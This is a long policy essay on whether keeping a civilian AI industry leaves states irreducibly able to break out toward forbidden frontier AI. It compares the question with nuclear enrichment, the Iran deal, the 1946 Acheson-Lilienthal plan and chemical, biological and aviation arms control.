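# Whether a civilian AI industry makes strategic AI latency unavoidable

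## Latency, frontier AI programmes and the argument for unavoidability

In the study of arms control, latency is the ability to produce fairly quickly a capability that one has renounced and does not have. The idea comes from nuclear policy. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations and has promised never to build a bomb has centrifuges and physicists, so it has latency whether or not anyone in its government wants a weapon. If the government decides to build one after all, openly or in secret, from what the country already holds, that decision is called a breakout. The breakout time is the time from that decision until the first weapon is ready, and the shorter it is, the more latency the country has.

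The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Several proposals would have states close their frontier programmes, meaning efforts to build AI at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. States would keep their civilian AI industries, meaning the firms, staff, data centres and models that provide AI products and services. A sceptic can reply that a civilian industry contains most of what a frontier programme needs, so the ability to restart one never goes away. Irreducible latency is the latency that would remain under every agreement that preserves the civilian industry.

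### Strategic latency

The broader term "strategic latency" comes from Zachary Davis and Michael Nacht, whose Strategic Latency Project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how new technologies both help and threaten national security. Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, used it to describe a condition in which technologies that could give a military or economic advantage "remain untapped". Scores of countries run nuclear reactors, which give them a head start towards a weapon, but only nine have acquired an arsenal. Davis was puzzled by this restraint, and concluded that latent capabilities tend to lie dormant until political forces combine to create the intent to use them.

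The meaning had shifted by the time of *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht 2018), which uses the term for the "Janus-faced potential" of most technologies to do both good and harm. The editors find the "essence" of latency in civilian groundwork that a state can later turn to military ends, and their example is Chinese research in neurobiology. If latency is this double potential, nobody can avoid it without giving up the technology. But if it is the time a state needs to reach a particular forbidden capability, it is a quantity that an agreement might change.

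Davis never expected latency to disappear. He observed that important technologies increasingly come out of private firms while governments try to catch up, and that a state might cultivate latency on purpose as a hedge, citing Japan's civilian nuclear industry as an example. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) has since urged Europe to build its own "AI latency". Davis advised keeping latency "as latent as possible for as long as possible".

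### What a frontier programme consumes

The biggest item is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. This definition comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how long a pause in AI development can hold. Laboratories use compute for two kinds of work. Training makes or improves a model by adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers inside it. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

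Training has two stages, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* explains (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as science problems or programming, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Because those attempts are themselves inference, a hall of chips running a model may be serving the public or generating attempts used to train a stronger model.

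The size of a training run is usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A compute ceiling is a treaty limit on the FLOP used to train one model.

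Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. One H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would take about nine and a half months to do 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand would take a month and draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is the output of a small power station.

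That sum covers only the final run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for auditing how AI companies use their chips, Dean and Larsen (2026) also count as capabilities work experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these activities. In their hypothetical example of a company racing ahead, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute and ordinary customer service 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent is used to serve customers whose exchanges then feed back into training.

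As that last 2 per cent shows, customers supply data as well as revenue. A programme needs text and code for pretraining, and problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. A company with a large business has a steady source of both.

Existing models are an input too. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. A developer can also skip part of the work by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, or by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).

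People with the skills to contribute to frontier research are harder to count, but Scher and colleagues guess that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Some of their work produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

Customers pay for much of frontier AI development. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock market filing, puts its revenue for the same quarter at $16.8 billion and its future compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A government that broke out would not need customers' money in the short run, because the industry would already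 have bought the chips.

### The argument

The case for unavoidable latency comes down to three premises:

1. Commercial AI and a frontier programme use the same inputs.
2. A state can redirect those inputs fast enough to matter strategically.
3. No agreement can remove or disable them without dismantling the industry.

If all of this is true, any state with a thriving AI economy holds irreducible latency.

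For chips, premise 1 looks strong. Gan's model treats customer inference, capability research and safety research as shares of a single stock, so any chip time that customers give up can go to researchers. In Dean and Larsen's example, when an imaginary company slows down, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent of its compute and customer service rises to 51 per cent, and the reverse reallocation would be a breakout.

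Neither work reports an actual conversion, though, and chips are only one input. A frontier programme will stall if it lacks any essential input, however much it has of the others. So the premise also depends on whether commercial data centres have the internal networks that a large training run needs, whether commercial models make good starting points, and whether engineers who build products know how to train at the frontier. The answers may well differ between countries.

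Scher and colleagues raise premise 2 as an objection to their own draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would stop work towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but leave existing chips in use under monitoring. They concede that a state that flouted the treaty might then move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, they think the same state might need a decade or more. These are rough judgements with no calculation behind them. They still chose to let the chips stay in use because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough.

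A breakout is fast enough to matter only if it succeeds before other parties can detect it and respond. The response window is the time they need to do so. Gan uses the phrase a little differently, to mean the time a country actually gets, which shrinks during a pause as stocks of compute grow. Algorithmic progress could shorten it further. Evidence on both trends, and on how long a conversion takes, is therefore relevant to premise 2.

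It is also unclear what level of capability would count as a breakout in AI. For nuclear weapons, the threshold is a first bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that even an old and crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. A breakout time for AI therefore means little until an agreement specifies the level of capability it forbids, since a state might be weeks from a model slightly better than the permitted ones but years from superintelligence.

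The same commentary states the thinking behind premise 3 most clearly. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI has no such "excludable" input. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Algorithms and trained models are information that anyone can copy.

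This is a good argument about proliferation, the spread of a technology to states that lack it, but it is weaker support for premise 3, which concerns states that already have the chips. Those chips can be of little use for a breakout if inspectors monitor them or if the hardware or network prevents large training runs. Reports of smuggling do not establish whether such measures work.

Whether a civilian AI industry makes strategic latency unavoidable depends largely on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell permitted from forbidden use of a technology, and on integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and military or other secret activity. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence,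 a term that usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Yet one of the remedies it proposes is an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications, which could work only if somebody can tell the two apart. The record of civilian nuclear power and other dual-use industries bears on whether this is possible, as do the terms of the AI agreements drafted so far.

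### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Suppose the premises hold. The word "unavoidable" can still mean quite different things:

- **Latency stays above zero.** Under every agreement that leaves the industry in being, a breakout remains possible and takes some finite time.
- **Breakout time stays shorter than the response window.** Under every such agreement, a state that breaks out succeeds before others can answer.
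- **Latency cannot fall at all while the industry exists.** No term in any agreement lengthens breakout time, even by a week.

The claim that latency is unavoidable is nearly trivial if it means only that latency stays above zero. Scher and colleagues estimate a breakout time of a decade or more for a world that has got rid of its AI chips and the factories that make them. That is still a finite time, so even dismantling the industry would not make latency avoidable in this sense.

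The other two claims are much stronger, and they do not follow from premise 3 as worded. An agreement might be able to slow the redirection of the inputs even if it cannot *remove* them. To show that latency cannot fall, the premise would have to rule out any slowing.

An invented case shows how the claims differ. The AI companies of a country called Norland run 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, and training the forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP. With no agreement in force, the government could seize the site, spend a month preparing and train the model in another month, so the breakout time is two months. Other states would need a month to notice and three more to organise a response, so the response window is four months and Norland would have the model before they could act.

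Now Norland joins an agreement and spreads its chips over ten sites of 10,000 each, with links between them too slow for training one model across several sites. Customers notice no difference, because each site can run finished models on its own. A government that seized one site would still need a month to prepare, and then about nine and a half months to train a model. Breakout time has risen from two months to ten and a half, while the response window is still four months. Norland's latency remains above zero, but measured by breakout time it has fallen to about a fifth of what it was, and other states now have months to spare.

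The example depends on assumptions chosen to produce its result. A real country in Norland's position might truck its chips to a single site, use training methods that tolerate slow links, or start from a commercial model whose training had already used most of the 10²⁶ FLOP. The example shows only that latency above zero does not entail either of the stronger claims.

One of those stronger claims would hold again if other governments needed a year to agree on a response. Norland would then finish first from its ten separate sites, using the same chips and still taking ten and a half months. So whether a breakout finishes before the response depends partly on how quickly foreign governments can act, which can't be determined from facts about Norland's own industry.

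## How far civilian nuclear power was separated from bomb-making

Suppliers can withhold enriched uranium from most of the civilian nuclear industry, but they have much less control over states that make their own reactor fuel. People who doubt that arms control can work for AI often say, as the AI Frontiers commentary did, that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold in this way. But the states that make their own fuel are the useful comparison for a country that wants to keep its AI companies.

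### Running reactors on imported fuel

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The other bomb material, plutonium, builds up in the fuel of an ordinary reactor but stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a chemical plant separates it, a process called reprocessing.

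A country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. It can buy fuel abroad, then store the spent fuel or ship it away. Iran's power station at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Bushehr were all that Iran had, a breakout would have to begin with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. That usually takes years, and foreign intelligence services could detect the plant.

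Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can explode, is a chokepoint because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. A country can have reactors, nuclear engineers and a regulator and still be unable to make any.

### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

Some countries do enrich uranium for their own reactors, and their civilian nuclear power is much less separate from bomb-making. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 4.5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 118 of the other 139 atoms. Removing another 17 brings the uranium to 20 per cent, and removing only four more brings it to weapons grade.

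Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The standard formula gives the following shares for a plant that starts from natural uranium and discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235:

| Uranium-235 content | Where it occurs | Share of the work needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 per cent | Ceiling in the 2015 Iran deal | 59 per cent |
| 4.5 per cent | Fuel for Bushehr | 65 per cent |
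| 20 per cent | Fuel for some research reactors | 89 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Iran's most enriched stockpile | 97 per cent |

Commercial enrichment plants are also large enough to produce bomb material quickly. A large power reactor uses around twenty tonnes of enriched uranium a year, which takes roughly 125,000 units of separative work to produce. The uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. A plant big enough to fuel a single power station could therefore enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in a little over two weeks, once technicians had reconnected its centrifuges for the higher enrichment. It would need only days if it started from fuel it had already made.

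The chokepoint separates countries that buy fuel from countries that make it. For those that make it, an agreement has to limit the size of the plant and the stock of material, and raise the chance of getting caught.

### The arithmetic of the Iran deal

The best documented attempt to separate civilian nuclear power from bomb-making is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the realistic aim was to make breakout a harder and less attractive choice, not to make it impossible. American negotiators had instructions to seek a breakout time of one year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They used the term more narrowly than it is used for AI, counting only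 the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time to build the bomb itself.

In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. The nuclear deal reached that month allowed 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and all had to be the IR-1, Iran's oldest and least capable model. Iran also had to cut its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015), and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent.

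A rough calculation gives breakout times close to the official ones. It assumes that a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and that an IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units a year.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching | 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Separative work per year | about 9,200 units | about 4,550 units |
| Low-enriched stockpile | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
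| Work remaining for one bomb | about 1,300 units | about 4,400 units |
| Time at full output | just under 2 months | just under 12 months |

The remaining work differs so much because of the stockpile. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs, so it could have started from that and used it wastefully. The permitted 300 kilograms contained only about seven kilograms of uranium-235, and Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to get the rest of what a bomb needs. Official estimates for the period before the deal were a little longer, at two to three months, partly because this calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

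The limits on centrifuges and on the uranium stockpile each lengthened breakout time. With half the centrifuges but the old stockpile, breakout would have taken about three and a half months. With the small stockpile and all 10,200 centrifuges, it would have taken nearly six. Defense One notes that negotiators could therefore allow a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges. With the stockpile held at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed 13 times the enrichment capacity to break out in four weeks, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*.

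Whether a one-year breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly other countries can detect a dash for the bomb and respond. JINSA (2022), an American think tank critical of the deal, warned that a breakout time below two months could make it hard for the United States and its partners to do so effectively. By that standard, Iran was near the threshold in 2015, and the deal moved it well away.

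The one-year breakout estimate covered only declared sites. The US government thought Iran was more likely to enrich weapons material at a secret plant, which centrifuge limits at known plants would not prevent. To address that risk, the deal relied on inspections, including access to undeclared sites. Its limits were also set to expire. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated from Iran's enrichment plan that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

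### What became of the deal

The deal did not last long enough for that to matter. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. By June 2020 estimates of breakout time ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week".

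State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the old limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time but not restored it to a full year, because Iranian engineers had gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. An agreement can require a country to ship out uranium and store centrifuges under seal, but it can't remove what engineers have learned.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, and US intelligence afterwards estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*. UN sanctions returned that September. A second campaign of strikes began in February 2026 and ended with a memorandum,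 signed in June, in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that the memorandum does not itself block any route to a bomb. By late November talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

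Bombing thus gained roughly as much time as the deal had promised, but it left inspectors unable to tell what was going on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has not been able to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since the first strikes. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes how the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes began. The only site its inspectors have visited since is Bushehr.

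Iran kept its power station throughout. Breakout time rose from a few months to a year and then fell to under a week, but not because Iran changed how it generated nuclear electricity. Nuclear latency can therefore fall while a civilian nuclear industry exists. The deal even left Iran a working enrichment programme, but it did not hold once the governments that had signed it stopped complying.

### The plan of 1946

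The idea of separating the dangerous part of the nuclear industry from the rest is almost as old as the bomb. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the State Department's second-ranking official, asked a panel of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the panel, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began with a difficulty that now troubles people who think about AI. It described atomic energy for peaceful purposes and for bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations merely promised not to make weapons, each would have to take the others' word for it. The report's panel studied inspection in detail as a remedy and unanimously rejected it as the sole safeguard.

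Some of the panel's reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, and a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors. They would also have to understand the technology as well as the people running it, because nobody can look for a device that works on a principle they have never heard of. The panel also expected that good scientists would not want a career of auditing and suspicion, and that citizens of the inspected country would resent being questioned. But it thought rivalry was the deepest problem. As long as each nation ran plants that it could readily convert to making bombs, each would fear that the others were about to convert theirs, and that fear would give it a motive to cheat.

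They proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations and giving it to an international authority, which would run the plants as well as police them. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, or turning that material into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if it could solve one of these problems after "relatively minor operational changes". Uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production were all classed as dangerous. Radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and certain power reactors counted as safe, and nations or private firms could run those.

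The safe power reactors would burn "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material blended so that it could not be used in a bomb without difficult further processing. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a government that seized the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. This was an estimate of breakout time, made decades before the Iran talks, and the panel did not require that time to be unlimited.

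Under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan, an international authority would own the reactors that made fuel for the safe ones. These reactors would also generate electricity, about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, so the authority would own about half of all atomic power. The report predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the technology changed. It did, because denaturing protected plutonium much less than hoped, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium.

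The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan at the United Nations, and the world ended up with roughly the arrangement that the panel had thought hopeless, in which nations own the plants and the IAEA inspects them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so this arrangement has done better than the panel predicted. But alliances, sanctions and suppliers who refuse to sell enrichment technology have also helped, so the arrangement's record is little evidence of how well inspection works alone.

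### Japan

Japan, Davis's example of a hedge, is the standard case of latency alongside a large civilian industry. It had 54 power reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it can both enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It owns roughly 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, with most of it stored in Britain and France and nearly nine tonnes in Japan. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the domestic stock could supply about a thousand.

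Japan is further from the bomb than "a turn of the screwdriver," as people sometimes put it. Its engineers would still have to design a weapon, make its metal core and explosives, and fit it to a missile, all while IAEA inspectors were watching the plutonium. Outside guesses at how long this would take range from several months to a few years. Published breakout times for uranium measure how long it takes to get the material, and by that measure Japan's latency is already close to complete.

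Japan could generate most of its nuclear electricity without enriching uranium or separating plutonium itself. Its reactors run mainly on low-enriched uranium, which it could import, and separated plutonium supplies only a little of their fuel. South Korea has run more than twenty reactors for decades without a commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, largely because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both. The two countries have comparable industries and engineers but very different stocks of material that could be used in bombs. Japan is closer to a weapon because of how it chose to handle its fuel, and another government with the same power stations could have chosen differently.

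### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Two statistical studies seem to disagree. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that this help makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to leaders who have a reason to want one.

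Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than those without to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes raise technical capability, but argues that their political effects work against proliferation. A power programme draws foreign attention, so outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons effort alongside it. It also gives a government more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

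The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements and Miller counted power programmes. A cooperation agreement may cover training, research reactors or fuel technology, and a country can sign one without ever building a power station. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek more civilian help, which would produce some of Fuhrmann's correlation even if the help had no effect. Miller's test could miss a moderate effect of power programmes, because so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons.

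More important for the argument about latency, both studies measured what governments did, not what they *could* do. Many countries have some latency and show no sign of planning a bomb, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) notes. Japan supports Miller's result because it has never tried to build a weapon, yet it has more latency than almost any other country without one. Iran's breakout time was below one week in the same year that US intelligence judged Iran was not building a bomb. Miller's result therefore gives some reason to worry less about what states with latency will do, but it does not show that their latency is small.

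### What AI would need for the comparison to hold

Fissile material works as a chokepoint because every bomb needs it, power stations can use imported fuel, and operators cannot convert a reactor to enrich uranium. AI would have a comparable chokepoint if a frontier programme needed a step that a commercial industry could do without.

Large-scale training is the obvious candidate for AI's counterpart to uranium enrichment. A company can sell a service built on a model that somebody else trained, much as Bushehr sells electricity from Russian fuel. But the chips that run a model can often train one as well, whereas a reactor can't enrich uranium, so an ordinary AI data centre might count as dangerous under the 1946 test. Much of the work needed to make a forbidden model may also have gone into a finished one already, just as much of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already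 gone into reactor fuel. In the Iran deal, the cut in the uranium stockpile did more than the cut in centrifuges, and a limit on chips that ignored the models already in circulation could similarly miss the larger part of the problem.

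## Telling civilian from forbidden use in other dual-use industries

Few businesses outside the nuclear industry have any use for a uranium centrifuge, so inspecting centrifuges disrupts few other businesses. Chemical plants, biology laboratories and aircraft are much more common, and governments have tried to keep all three from serving as cover for weapons programmes. They built a working inspection system for chemicals, signed a treaty on biological weapons that has no inspection system, and reached no agreement on civil aviation in the 1930s.

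### Detection and disclosure

A government that signs an arms control treaty wants to learn enough about its rival to catch cheating. It also wants the rival's inspectors to learn as little as possible about it beyond whether it is complying. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace each concern to a property of the technology.

Detection depends on how easily the military version of a technology can be told apart from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by whether the two versions look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how long conversion takes. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, so foreign intelligence services can count battleships from a distance. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them from the inside.

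Inspectors learn more by accident when a technology is more integrated into the economy and the army, and integration rises as the technology gets cheaper and finds more uses. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check compliance. They would see power systems that competitors would like to copy, and they would learn how many drones the country could build in a war and where to bomb the production lines. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the rest of the economy or the army.

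Low distinguishability between civilian and forbidden uses makes inspection necessary, but high integration means that inspectors may also see other sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements that rely on intelligence services or restricted inspections. Example: warships |
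| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible, with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. Example: cyber weapons |

To test the theory, they wrote case studies of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They scored each as high or low on distinguishability and on integration in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Some technologies changed scores over time, which gave 29 episodes in all. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

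That tally probably overstates the support for the theory. The same researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, which counts as strong support because no treaty limits them, even though governments have had little reason to want one.

Two technologies whose scores changed provide better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, when the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on missiles in the SALT treaties.

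Forbidden uses of satellites became harder to tell from civilian ones. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence was confident it could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without any system for checking satellites. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both the American and Soviet armed forces depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Hostility alone does not explain the first round's failure, since the same governments signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979.

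### Chemicals

The nerve agent sarin and the antifreeze ingredient ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless liquids with no smell. Many commercial chemical plants make a range of products on the same equipment and could switch to a warfare agent quickly. The chemical industry also supplies almost every other industry. If having chemical companies gives a country a latent weapons capability, most industrial countries have had one for a century.

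The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, begins by defining any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Britain had proposed a cruder version in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). It would have banned substances with no use except chemical warfare, and those with peaceful uses only where the owner intended to use them as weapons.

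Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also lists specific chemicals. The strictest schedule covers chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, including sarin and mustard agent. Another covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and a third covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the lists because waterworks everywhere need it, so a chlorine bomb is illegal only because of its purpose.

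Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and international inspectors visit them. Western governments had insisted on mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets but came to accept inspections too, and Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons for this in the appendix to their study. Domestic regulators already inspected chemical plants in many countries, and the technology was old enough that a visitor would learn little of value to a competitor. The convention also lets a host government cover sensitive equipment and lock data in a safe before inspectors come in.

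The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the civilian chemical industry in place, so some latency remains. But governments that joined had to destroy their stockpiles and give up their weapons factories, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. A government that broke out today would have to make the agent, fill munitions and train troops to use them, whereas in 1980 the superpowers could have taken filled shells out of a depot.

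The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every member from cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Most governments can tolerate the remaining latency because chemical weapons rarely decide a war, so other states can still respond after an attack. If a forbidden AI model gave its owner a decisive and lasting advantage, a response after the fact might come too late.

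### Biotechnology

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Scientists studying a natural outbreak grow and test pathogens in much the same way as scientists building a weapon. Most weapons programmes have been small, and governments have hidden them inside defensive research.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no standing inspection regime. The technical obstacle is that useful inspections would have to cover a huge number of drug companies, hospitals and universities. But politics mattered as much. The Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections in 1972, and the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons, thought such weapons had little military value and assumed that the Soviets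 would have little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union built up a large secret programme in violation of the treaty. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in the early 2000s amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

This comparison exposes a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They give modern biotechnology the same scores as chemistry: hard to distinguish, rare in the armed forces and common in the civilian economy. The scores alone would have predicted the same result for both, yet the chemical industry accepted inspectors and the biotechnology industry fought them. Their explanation is that biotechnology companies depended on recent discoveries that they had to keep secret, while chemical companies had fewer secrets and were used to inspections. This is plausible, but they arrived at it by studying the two histories.

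AI developers, like biotechnology companies, have trade secrets that inspections could expose. A visitor to a frontier laboratory could learn training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for. The chips are less secret, since many companies buy the same ones from the same few suppliers, so an inspector who only counted chips would learn fewer secrets than one who read the laboratory's code.

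### Civil aviation

At the League of Nations' 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva, many delegates feared bombers more than any other weapon. They also feared that abolishing bombers would achieve little while airlines kept large aircraft. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, but Germany had one of Europe's largest airlines.

The French delegation pointed out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that anyone could turn a civil aircraft into a military one by fitting weapons to it. A country with a small air force therefore had to worry about its neighbour's airliners, and any limit on air forces would depend on controlling civil aviation too.

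France proposed letting countries and their citizens own aircraft only up to a certain empty weight, which the memorandum left blank. Only international bodies could own heavier transport aircraft. They would license international companies to fly the routes, with pilots drawn from all the member states, and the League could requisition the whole fleet against an aggressor. The French admitted that weight might be too crude a measure and that the treaty might have to limit engine power as well. Other campaigners went further and wanted to give the League its own air force and airline, according to an article on the period published by Cambridge University Press (2021).

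Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 relied on design rules and inspection. Governments would promise to ban civil aircraft built for eventual use in war, or designed to make military fittings easier to install. They would report every civil aircraft to the League, along with the usual route, home airfield and intended use of large ones. League inspectors could examine any civil aircraft at reasonable times. Countries might abolish military aircraft completely if this supervision worked, but otherwise each would keep a minimum number. In the meantime, the draft would have cut the air forces of Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States to 500 aeroplanes each.

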